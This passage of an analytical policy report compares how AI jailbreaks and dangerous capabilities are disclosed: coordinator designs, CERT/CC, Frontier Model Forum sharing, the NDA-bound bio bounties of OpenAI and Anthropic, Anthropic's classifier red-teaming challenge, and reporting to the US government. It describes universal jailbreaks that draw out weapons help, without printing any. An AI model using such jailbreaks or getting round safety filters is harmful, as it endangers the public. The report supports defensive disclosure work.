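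The designs also differ in how much each party learns. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want confidentiality terms that let the finder describe the work in general terms after a fix or a set period, but keep the full prompts and the harmful answers confidential even then. Longpre and Appel do not specify which of the center's subscribers would receive the prompts. Company D could use the prompts to test its own filter, but it would then have a working jailbreak for A's model, and so might hundreds of other app makers.

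Tag routing works better for reports about a biased hiring tool because the evidence is safe to share, many employers would want to see it, and there is little reason to check the finder's identity. The two designs could therefore work side by side, with the general center passing jailbreaks to the clearinghouse.

### AI flaws at CERT/CC

CERT/CC already does some of this work. In 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber found a vulnerability in Cylance's malware detector, which relied on machine learning, and CERT/CC published a notice about it. Cattell and colleagues note that the flaw never received a CVE number, and they knew of only two machine learning flaws that had received one by early 2024. Many security teams track flaws by CVE number, so they could easily have missed the Cylance case.

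In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021), CERT/CC researchers Spring and Householder considered what would happen if machine learning flaws received CVE numbers, including flaws in individual trained models and in the algorithms behind them. Many companies' products can use the same algorithm, so there may be no single vendor to notify of a flaw in it. Academic researchers already knew about many such flaws, but Spring and Householder saw no clear way for that knowledge to reach the people running the affected systems. They thought CVE numbers could help connect the two groups.

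In 2023 the Software Engineering Institute set up a separate AI Security Incident Response Team. When it launched, the institute's director, Paul Nielsen, told Carnegie Mellon University that the team's research reinforced the need for "a coordination center in the AI ecosystem". Finders report AI flaws through CERT/CC's ordinary form. A leader of the effort said in a Federal News Network interview, *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*, that it shares information with more than 3,900 companies. That figure measures CERT/CC's reach rather than the number of AI flaws it has passed on.

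CERT/CC staff published lessons from their machine learning cases in 2024. Longpre and colleagues cite that work as a sign that coordinators have begun to handle AI flaws, but conclude that people who report such flaws still rarely use coordinators. FLARE-AI is meant to change this by sending reports to VINCE, the online platform where CERT/CC manages its cases. Specialists from CERT/CC and the AI response team would review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. McIlvenny says the specialists could also issue CVE numbers and public notices. Because people would decide whom to contact, they might think of company C even if the finder had not.

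Neither FLARE-AI's designers nor Carnegie Mellon has published a count of reports that went through VINCE to several developers. The route has also become more complicated since FLARE-AI launched in July 2026, because the US cybersecurity agency CISA scheduled its own platform, VINCE-NT, for September 17, 2026. From November 17, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has to use VINCE-NT, according to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC)'s *Vulnerability Reporting Form*. Unless FLARE-AI adds a connection to the new platform, a finder who wants to reach both CERT/CC and CISA will have to file twice.

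CERT/CC's platform, VINCE, is also carrying more software cases. Gold Eagle, a federal program that collects and checks software vulnerabilities found by AI tools, discloses them through VINCE, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. The CVE Program's (2026) notes from a July 2026 forum describe growing workloads at every stage, from triage to repair. Reports about AI models will have to compete for attention with this much larger flow of software flaws.

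Some researchers doubt that a software coordinator is the right model. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that cybersecurity's reporting methods will fail if carried over to AI. Its warning is useful for triage and repair, where AI flaws differ most from software bugs. It is less persuasive as an argument against having CERT/CC pass on reports, because a developer needs to hear about a jailbreak whether or not the fix resembles a software patch.

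### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The companies that build the most advanced models have their own channel, the Frontier Model Forum. This industry-supported nonprofit's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Before that, the Forum had helped notify researchers at other firms about several jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing.

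The agreement covers information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model; and "capabilities of concern", including help with CBRN weapons. A member could therefore report a dangerous capability through the channel even if no safeguard had failed. Many ordinary vulnerability programs would not accept such a report.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, designing tests or preparing for incidents. The Forum also set up legal safeguards to protect intellectual property and avoid breaching antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that a narrow scope keeps the exchange useful because the people working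 on a particular risk receive information they can act on. A vague mandate can flood recipients with reports of little value and still fail to reach the people who most need a warning.

Some evidence suggests that members use the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and had used the channel to develop test data on biological and cyber risks. In May the Forum added that the exchange had led to concrete safety improvements at member firms. It did not say how many reports members had shared, what they had fixed or how quickly they had warned each other. An online forum comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, notes that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. Barton-Cooper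 and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the channel.

These confidential exchanges also complicate the claim that developers do not warn rivals. Longpre and colleagues looked for evidence of sharing in reporting systems and in conversations with experts, and could easily have missed private exchanges between Forum members. Still, the agreement does only part of a coordinator's job. An outside finder cannot use it to alert all six companies, because a member must first receive the report and then choose to share it. SpaceXAI is not a member, and neither are the Chinese companies behind many leading open-weight models. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers.

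The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, argued before a congressional subcommittee that governments should strengthen channels like this one before creating others, because building on trusted relationships is faster than starting a new institution (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). That is probably true for six companies that already have an agreement, though he runs one of the channels he recommends. Strengthening that channel would do little for a finder whose report the first company ignores.

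### Attackers and leaks

A center that gathers unrepaired jailbreaks would be an attractive target. FLARE-AI's designers answer this objection by not storing reports.

A reporting form can work well without storing reports, but a clearinghouse would need case records to recognize duplicates, remind companies that have not replied, decide when an embargo should end and calculate repair times. It would also hold shared sets of examples for training filters. It could limit the damage from a break-in by keeping prompts apart from case records and deleting them once every affected company had tested its fix. Deleting the prompts would make it harder to check whether an old jailbreak worked on a new model, unless each developer kept them for its own tests.

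Each additional recipient adds to the risk of a leak. Suppose each one independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking a finding during the embargo. With four recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 4 percent, but with 50 it is about 40 percent. The real risk depends on who the recipients are, and Chainguard's early release of the PHP fixes shows that even a trusted company may decide an embargo no longer makes sense. Tag subscriptions are especially risky if anyone can subscribe, since an attacker could sign up to receive every new jailbreak.

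The center could admit only verified organizations and, as with FLARE-AI's planned access controls, send most of them a short warning without the prompts. The clearinghouse would keep its list short from the start, which would leave out app makers such as company D. D loses little by being left out if A can fix the model for everyone who uses it, but if D runs its own copy of an open-weight model, it may need the warning as much as A does.

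### Getting developers to take part

A coordinator cannot make a company fix a reported flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave concede that FLARE-AI depends on labs choosing to engage, and their own plan also needs labs to pay for bounties and share remedies. They suspect that labs' current silence is partly due to fear of lawsuits, because a written record of a risk could later be used to prove negligence. A clearinghouse would create such a record whether or not the company replied. That could push the company to fix the flaw, but it also gives a cautious legal department a reason to refuse to join.

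CERT/CC can put pressure on a slow software vendor by publishing a flaw after 45 days. A coordinator can hardly make the same threat with a jailbreak that draws out dangerous instructions, since publishing it would mainly endanger the public. The clearinghouse could apply pressure more safely by publishing statistics on how long companies take to fix flaws. It could report, for example, that one company usually takes ten days to fix a severe jailbreak and another takes ninety, without describing any of the jailbreaks. The face-recognition audits give some reason to think this could work, because the companies named in public later cut their error rates.

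The center would need to present the figures carefully. A high report count might reflect a model's popularity rather than weak safeguards, because popular models would attract more testers. Repair times are easier to compare, but publishing one while the jailbreak still works would show attackers which model to try.

Companies might also cooperate less if governments receive reports at the same time they do. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will limit what they share if taking part exposes them to regulatory reporting duties. This objection applies more to the remedies labs would share during an embargo, which only the labs can supply, than to the clearinghouse's reports, which come from outsiders and which companies therefore can't withhold.

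### Who would pay and who would be in charge

Neither Longpre and Appel nor Barton-Cooper and Gleave estimate what their center would cost. The clearinghouse looks more expensive, because it would need weapons and security specialists to grade findings and staff to check identities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have participating labs fund the bounties but do not explain who would pay for the rest.

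If the labs paid for the whole clearinghouse, they could threaten to withdraw their funding when it published unflattering statistics. The US Department of Homeland Security funded the Software Engineering Institute's work on its 2022 protocol for disclosures involving many parties. Government funding like this makes a coordinator less dependent on the companies it contacts, but leaves it exposed to changes in federal budgets and priorities. Foreign developers may also hesitate to send details of their models' weaknesses to a body that depends on the US government.

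Longpre and colleagues write that a central coordinator would need governance that parties with competing interests can trust, but they do not design it. One workable arrangement would combine fixed multiyear fees from developers with money from governments or foundations, and give no funder a veto over what the center publishes. Finders as well as developers would need seats on its board, because finders who came to see the center as the companies' agent could go back to posting jailbreaks on social media.

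## Developers' own bounties under confidentiality agreements

Because no clearinghouse is operating, anyone who wants payment for a dangerous jailbreak has to go to the company that made the model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic among the leading developers offer concrete ways to report jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. OpenAI and Anthropic each run a bounty for jailbreaks that get a model to help with biological weapons. Both accept only selected applicants, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal what they find.

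### The developers' case

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains why a developer would pay for jailbreaks. The company expects that someone without expertise who wanted to build a weapon would need dozens of answers from a model over weeks or months. Such a person would get little use from a trick that works once and much more from a universal jailbreak that keeps the model's answers accurate and detailed, so Anthropic pays more for jailbreaks that work on more questions and produce better answers.

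A closed program lets the developer choose who handles dangerous material. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, and also invites biology testers it already trusts. Anthropic gives its testers a set of questions and free access to its newest model, with the same filters that apply to ordinary users. It can then check whether its monitoring detects a tester who gets past the filters, which it could not learn from an emailed report.

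The developer can also act on a report quickly. Anthropic says it can often adjust its filters within one to ten days. To see how much known jailbreaks help in blocking later ones, it split about 16,000 prompts from earlier testing into two halves by date. It had a language model write variations on the earlier half, trained a filter on them, and tested the filter on the later half. The share of successful attacks fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. The filter also wrongly blocked 21.5 percent of one set of harmless advanced biology questions, up from 17.9 percent.

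Anthropic also wants its bounty to compete with criminal buyers. In 2025 it offered between $1,500 and $26,000, and calculated that a skilled tester who needed 50 hours to find a top-quality jailbreak would earn $520 an hour. It hires outside firms to watch black markets for jailbreaks, and said it might raise its rewards if jailbreaks turned out to be worth more. The report gives no black-market prices, so readers cannot judge whether $26,000 was enough.

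### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI opened its first biology bounty in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. The prompt had to work from a clean chat, with no earlier conversation. The first team to get all ten answers with several different prompts could win $10,000.

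| Announced | Model | Questions | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, only in the Codex desktop app | Five | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models | Not stated | $50,000 |

OpenAI changed the rules over time. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) added the condition that the prompt must not trigger the company's moderation. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) halved the number of questions and dropped the fixed prize for using several prompts, though OpenAI could still pay smaller sums for partial success. It gave no reason for either change.

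On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned these separate rounds into a continuing private program and doubled the top reward. The higher reward also applied to GPT-5.5 until testing of that model ended on July 27. Applications are now always open, which addresses one of Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaints, that bounties open for only a month or two at a time. Every version of the program has required an NDA.

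In November OpenAI raised its rewards for software flaws. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that an exceptional critical finding can now earn up to $172,000 with bonuses. Her article mentions no change to the biology program. A biology jailbreak can still earn more than most critical software flaws, which have a maximum basic reward of $30,000.

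None of the three later announcements reports what earlier rounds found, how many testers took part, how many hours they spent or whether anyone won the $25,000. OpenAI may have offered a larger reward in 2026 because nobody had succeeded and it wanted to attract more effort, or because somebody had succeeded and it wanted to find more jailbreaks.

### What one prompt can prove

When a single prompt gets answers to every question, anyone who obtains it could probably use it on new questions in the same field without knowing how it works. Success on every question also shows that the tester did not merely find one that the filters handle badly.

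The test can miss jailbreaks that are nearly as dangerous as those that pass. Suppose a prompt gets a useful answer 80 percent of the time, independently on each attempt. With one attempt per question, it has an 11 percent chance of succeeding on all of ten questions and a 33 percent chance of succeeding on all of five. With three attempts per question, the chance of succeeding on all ten rises to 92 percent. A real attacker can usually try again, so a test without second attempts would underestimate the danger. OpenAI does not state in its public terms how many attempts it allows.

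An attacker could also write a different prompt for each question, which the $10,000 prize in the 2025 rounds covered, or work toward an answer over a long conversation. The moderation rule excludes a prompt that gets every answer but triggers a moderation alert. This exclusion makes sense if OpenAI can step in before the attacker learns much, but not if the alert comes after the answers.

Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards protect less well against threats that require only a little guidance, though it considers those threats less likely. A jailbreak that reveals one crucial step and fails on everything else may be enough for some attackers, but it would not count as universal and might earn its finder little or nothing.

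### Anthropic's public challenge

Anthropic began offering invited testers up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in 2024 and gave them access to unreleased safeguards. These were Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen users' questions and the model's answers. In a two-month test, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get detailed answers to ten questions about weapons, and none found one jailbreak that worked on all ten. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the prototype they tested refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

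The company then put a version that needed less computing power online from February 3 to 10, 2025, and invited the public to try to break it. This time there were eight questions, all about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. The count includes only people who got past the first question, so the number who failed it is unknown.

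Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team of two, did so in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. The other two participants' methods did not meet its definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000 and published their names.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could repair them as soon as it noticed a jailbreak. But a real attacker could take longer than a week, and the successful jailbreaks came at the end of the challenge.

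According to the safeguards report, the four successful participants needed about 50 hours each on average, which seems to be the source of Anthropic's assumption about a skilled tester's time. Spread over all participants' 3,700 hours, however, the $55,000 comes to about $15 an hour, not $520. Someone who already has a jailbreak will compare the bounty with what a criminal would pay, but someone deciding whether to start looking also has to consider the likelihood of earning nothing.

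### Results from the continuing program

Later in 2025, Anthropic raised the top reward to $25,000 for an invitation-only test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its standing program now pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, and accepts applications at any time. The program covers only biological threats, whereas the public challenge was about chemical weapons.

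Unlike OpenAI's announcements, Anthropic's research papers include results from its bounties. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared several versions of Anthropic's filters by asking testers to get answers to eight questions about CBRN weapons. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it worked on more than five questions and produced at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. For an older version, testers submitted about 695,000 prompts and found 13 high-risk jailbreaks, four of which worked on all eight questions. For the newest version, testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and submitted about 198,000 prompts. They found one high-risk jailbreak, which did not work on all eight questions.

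This apparently large improvement rests on a small number of jailbreaks. At the older version's rate, 198,000 prompts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks. Even if the new filters were no better, there would be roughly a 12 percent chance of finding one or none, assuming the testers were equally skilled and each success was independent.

Participants in the bounty found no universal jailbreak in a third version, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that turns up nothing therefore shows only that its participants failed under its rules. As filters improve, finding each jailbreak also takes more unpaid work, so a developer may have to keep raising the reward to keep the same testers interested.

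Outside tests find fewer universal jailbreaks in models from the two companies with bounties, Anthropic and OpenAI. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75 percent of the time in at least one area of misuse. Its testers found none in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but many in SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks.

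The comparison does not show that bounties caused the difference, because a company that pays for jailbreaks probably spends more on its filters too. SpaceXAI also improved in one area, biology, without a jailbreak bounty. The leaderboard's expert-guided search found ten universal biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5.

### A cyber program without an NDA

In mid-2026 Anthropic opened a very different, unpaid program for reporting jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic announced it in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), along with a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that anyone can submit a finding without signing an NDA, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other developers.

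Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure explains the contrast with biology, because the program followed a government order that had taken Fable 5 offline. The subject matter may also explain part of the contrast. In describing its safeguards, Anthropic cites the security community's view that disclosing software vulnerabilities usually helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn what to repair. Publishing instructions for a biological weapon gives defenders no comparable benefit.

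That is a good reason to keep a model's dangerous answers secret, but it does not explain why a biology tester should need permission to say that a jailbreak once existed. The unpaid program also fits poorly with the argument about black markets, because criminals could obviously use help with cyberattacks. Anthropic may expect researchers to report these jailbreaks for credit, which an open program can offer more easily than a confidential one.

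### Silence after a fix

Participants in Anthropic's biology program may say that the program exists and that they belong to it. Without the company's consent, they may not reveal jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", or discuss the questions, the filters, the models or other testers. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Neither company's published terms set an end date for these restrictions.

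Suppose a tester reports a universal jailbreak and the developer blocks it. If a legislative committee later asks how often such safeguards fail, the tester cannot describe the case without permission. The developer can, and Anthropic's terms let the company keep and publish everything participants submit. Anthropic has published some unflattering results, including the jailbreaks that outside experts found, but the company still decides which failures the public hears about.

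Ordinary security researchers have also objected to NDAs in bug bounties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bounty program, asking why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". They also quote a commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, who was interested in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty but thought the NDA was a lot to ask. These are individual opinions, and neither company has said how many qualified people refuse to sign. If many do, the developer misses some of the expertise its bounty is meant to attract.

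### Warning another developer

A universal jailbreak for biology may work on both Claude and GPT models. A tester who has reported it to Anthropic under the NDA might want to warn OpenAI, but the agreement bars disclosure outside the program and has no published exception for other affected companies. Joining both programs might not solve the problem, because OpenAI's agreement covers the same finding. The tester could ask for permission, or hope that Anthropic passes the warning to OpenAI through the Frontier Model Forum.

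Anthropic is more open about ordinary security flaws. In its public security bounty, it tells researchers they are free to report similar flaws to other organizations and that it will never try to stop them. In May 2026, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued for the same principle in connection with Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organizations a powerful model for cyber defense. He wrote that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks (quoted in Quartz, 2026).

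His argument applies at least as well to biology. Keeping a prompt secret protects the public only until attackers get it, and every other affected model remains exposed in the meantime. Telling another developer's safety team carries some risk of a leak, but is much less risky than publishing the prompt.

### Finders outside the programs

Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a form for universal jailbreaks involving biological threats, and the security bounty's policy gives an email address for jailbreaks of any kind. Chemical-weapons jailbreaks, which the form leaves out, could go to that address. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the problem for Anthropic when they argue that a finder who is turned away, or who refuses to sign a confidentiality agreement, has nowhere safe to report a CBRN jailbreak.

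These routes offer finders much less than the bounty does. The page with the form does not promise payment, a reply or protection from an account ban. The security bounty promises an acknowledgment within three business days and a safe harbor from legal action, but it excludes jailbreaks, so a finder cannot be sure that either promise applies. OpenAI's July announcement mentions its other bounty programs but gives no way for people OpenAI has not accepted to report a biology jailbreak.

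Some finders go public instead. In June 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted on X what he presented as a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not show a real jailbreak of its safety systems. If it had been real, attackers could have learned of it at the same time as the company.

### Narrower agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic list the terms of their biology programs without explaining why confidentiality should continue after a flaw is fixed. There are reasonable arguments for keeping some of the material secret. A fix may stop the reported prompt but miss a close variation, and the same prompt may still work on another company's model. The developer may want to reuse its test questions, which could also point readers toward dangerous topics. Details of the filters would help people trying to get around them.

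These reasons all support keeping prompts, answers, questions and technical details confidential. They are much weaker reasons for hiding that a tester found a universal jailbreak, how long it took, or how quickly the company responded. Anthropic itself published this kind of information after the public challenge and in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar limit for their clearinghouse, whose confidentiality terms would let a finder speak generally after a fix or an agreed period. They want developers to adopt the same terms in their own programs now, with exceptions for notifying governments and other affected developers.

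| | Current biology programs | Fable 5 cyber program | Proposed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can submit | Accepted applicants | Anyone | Accepted applicants |
| Top reward | $50,000 at OpenAI, $35,000 at Anthropic | None | Not specified |
| May the finder describe a fixed jailbreak in general terms? | Only with the company's permission | Yes, after agreeing the timing | Yes |
| May the finder warn another affected developer? | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

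The agreed period matters most when the developer and the tester disagree. If the developer decides that a report does not show a universal jailbreak, it may never make a fix, and a rule that frees the tester only after a fix would then silence the tester permanently. Under the current terms, the NDA still binds a tester whose report earns nothing.

"General terms" would need a clear definition. A statement that a tester broke a model's biology safeguards in 40 hours, and that the company repaired them nine days later, would be useful to policymakers and give attackers little help. But naming the technique could be enough for an expert to reconstruct it. The developer could have a short, fixed time to check a draft for dangerous details, without the right to block a statement merely because it is embarrassing. Even a summary without such details should wait until other affected developers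 have had time to respond, because it would tell attackers that a working method exists.

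## Telling governments first about dangerous capabilities

If a model can help someone design a dangerous virus, its developer has no error to correct, and another company may train a model with the same ability a year later. Other people can still prepare. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can check orders more carefully, health agencies can start work on vaccines, and diplomats can warn allies. But a report that goes only to the developer may never reach them.

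In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien, Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed that finders tell the US government about dangerous capabilities before the public hears of them. They adapted the idea from coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) and revised it through interviews with 66 experts. They call these capabilities "dual-use" because many could also help defenders. For example, a model that finds weaknesses in a power grid's software can help the grid's operators repair them.

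An early warning is most useful while attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. That period may be short, since training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. An embargo would give many organizations time to prepare for a dangerous capability that will probably spread whatever the first developer does.

### Finders, a coordinator and defenders

In the proposal, finders include a developer's own testers, evaluators it hires, government testers and independent researchers. They would report to both the developer and a single coordinator, preferably a US government office. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the important ones to "defenders", meaning anyone who can reduce the harm, such as government agencies, AI companies, cloud providers and DNA sellers.

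Each kind of risk would have a standing working group led by one agency. O'Brien and colleagues tentatively suggest the Department of Health and Human Services for biological weapons, the Department of Homeland Security for chemical weapons, the National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear and radiological weapons, and CISA for cyberattacks. No agency is an obvious choice for models that act on their own, so the coordinator would handle those. A threat to hundreds of lives would go to the President and the National Security Council.

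The plan responds to four gaps that the researchers saw in US arrangements in 2024:

- **Evaluation:** Testers lacked reliable tests and did not agree on which capabilities were dangerous.
- **Reporting:** Finders had reasons to stay silent. Companies feared leaks of trade secrets, employees had no whistleblower protection, and someone who got a model to work out nuclear secrets might face prosecution. There was also no clear place to send a report.
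- **Coordination:** No agency had both the task and the resources to collect findings and distribute them.
- **Defense:** Responsibility for some risks, especially new ones such as deceptive models, was unclear.

The proposal mostly addresses the last three gaps and assumes that tests will improve. That assumption is important because a fast reporting channel would also spread false alarms quickly.

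### Mandatory and voluntary reports

O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to require reports from the developers of the most advanced models, with deadlines, penalties and protection for whistleblowers. As a precedent for deadlines, they cite a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. Each report would identify the model and include the results of all its dangerous-capability tests, the safeguards in place or planned, and the computing power used to train it. It would leave out the model's design, training data and training methods, which a thief could use to build a competing system.

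Other finders could report voluntarily through an online form. The government could also sign agreements in which finders promise complete information and agencies promise to use it only for stated purposes. Independent researchers would probably wait longest for attention. O’Brien and colleagues expect these researchers to send more reports than companies do, and less credible ones, and suggest automatically giving priority to trusted evaluators. This would save time, but a real finding from an unknown researcher could end up behind a company's routine test results.

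### Who tells whom in a bioweapon case

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the process with a hypothetical case. Academic biosecurity researchers test a new version of a company's biological design tool before release and discover that it could speed up work on biological weapons. They tell the company, which must then tell the coordinator if the law requires reports. If the law doesn't require a report and the company doesn't make one, the researchers can go to the coordinator themselves through a whistleblower channel.

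In the scenario, the coordinator sends the finding to the head of the biology working group, at either the Defense Department or Health and Human Services. The head has a military laboratory check it and brings in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Homeland Security's office for weapons of mass destruction, and nonproliferation staff at the State Department. Later the agencies may ask the company to restrict the tool to people with a reasonable use for it. They also work with DNA companies on better screening and may explore using the tool to design vaccines. They are forecast to have 6 to 12 months before many more people could build a similar tool and perhaps release it openly.

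If the company had already released the tool for download, limits on access would come too late, but the other measures would still help. Nobody in the scenario warns other AI developers, whose tools may have the same capability, and the DNA companies join only at the long-term stage. O'Brien and colleagues also don't explain when the academics may publish. CERT/CC and Project Zero give finders a date, but an academic who reports a dangerous capability under this plan could wait indefinitely.

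### The 2023 reporting duty and its repeal

When O'Brien and colleagues were writing, some US developers already had a duty to report under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023). Section 4.2(a)(i) required companies to give certain test results for potentially dangerous models to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

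O'Brien and colleagues thought this legal basis was weak because the order relied on a part of the Defense Production Act that the government had historically used for limited surveys of the defense industry. They doubted that it could support a complex reporting duty with no end date, and wanted Congress to pass a law instead. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025 (CGTN, 2026), ending the duty.

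The agencies that might have hosted the coordinator have changed too. The US AI Safety Institute has become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Another candidate, CISA, has lost staff and frozen many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) found that CISA was also absent from the administration's newest AI security project.

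### The June 2026 order

Section 2(d) of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order President Trump signed on June 2, gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with companies that chose to take part. Its job is to coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities, confirm them and help distribute patches, rather than to handle findings about dangerous AI capabilities. The clearinghouse became Gold Eagle, the program that discloses flaws through CERT/CC's platform.

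Gold Eagle can handle a vulnerability that an AI model finds in a bank's software, but section 2(d) doesn't cover a researcher's report that the model can help someone make a weapon. The clearinghouse therefore fills little of the coordination gap that O'Brien and colleagues described, even though they also called their coordinator a clearinghouse.

Section 3 comes closer to their idea. It has agencies develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Taking part is voluntary, and the section covers only cyber capabilities and provides no role for outside finders. In August, officials and leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework,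 but the government kept it private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Researchers therefore can't consult the framework to learn whether a finding would interest the government.

### What developers have promised

Developers have no general duty to report dangerous capabilities, so the government relies mainly on their promises. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies agreed to "work toward" sharing information with governments about dangerous or emerging capabilities. The commitment sets no deadline and does not define which capabilities count.

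Some companies later made more specific promises. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to notify a relevant US government body if a model needed more than the company's second level of protection. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 set a higher threshold, stating an aim to share information with authorities if a model reached a critical level of capability and posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. Under that wording, Google could choose not to tell authorities about a model once it judged its own safeguards sufficient. A health agency might still want to know, because the next company to build such a model may have weaker safeguards.

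Companies also let officials test models directly. Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI agreed to share early versions with CAISI before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Direct testing is more useful than a promise to report because the government can find capabilities the company missed. Companies do sometimes tell the government first, as Anthropic and OpenAI did before announcing in December 2026 that their models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

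The newest commitments are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The administration's task force has also told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A model behaving badly during use could produce such an incident, but a laboratory test that reveals a dangerous capability might not count as one, because nothing has gone wrong.

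### A proposed AI threat fusion center

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, thinks the government has focused too much on cyber risks. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026), she proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center that would deal first with biological risks and then with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Government and AI companies would govern it together.

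Companies would report dangerous capabilities, suspicious users' behavior patterns, and high-risk prompts and answers. The government would share intelligence with companies about who is trying to obtain weapons and how, because they need it to design realistic tests and filters. The center would also run its own classified tests. O'Brien and colleagues focus on warning the government, whereas Hersman also wants to help companies judge how serious their findings are.

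Secrecy would limit who could take part. Hersman expects only a small group of US citizens to receive security clearances, and the center to prepare less sensitive versions of its reports for others. Many AI company employees could never see the full intelligence behind a warning about their own model. She also gives independent finders no way to report to the center, so an academic would still have to persuade a company to pass on a finding.

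The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues that state-run clearinghouses encourage groupthink and regulatory capture, and that decentralized disclosure under shared norms is better. It cites the success of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber-defense program. Glasswing is good evidence for cybersecurity, where private companies run much of the vulnerable software and can repair it. It is less relevant to biology, where public agencies hold the intelligence and run many of the laboratories and disease-control programs.

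### What incident-reporting laws cover

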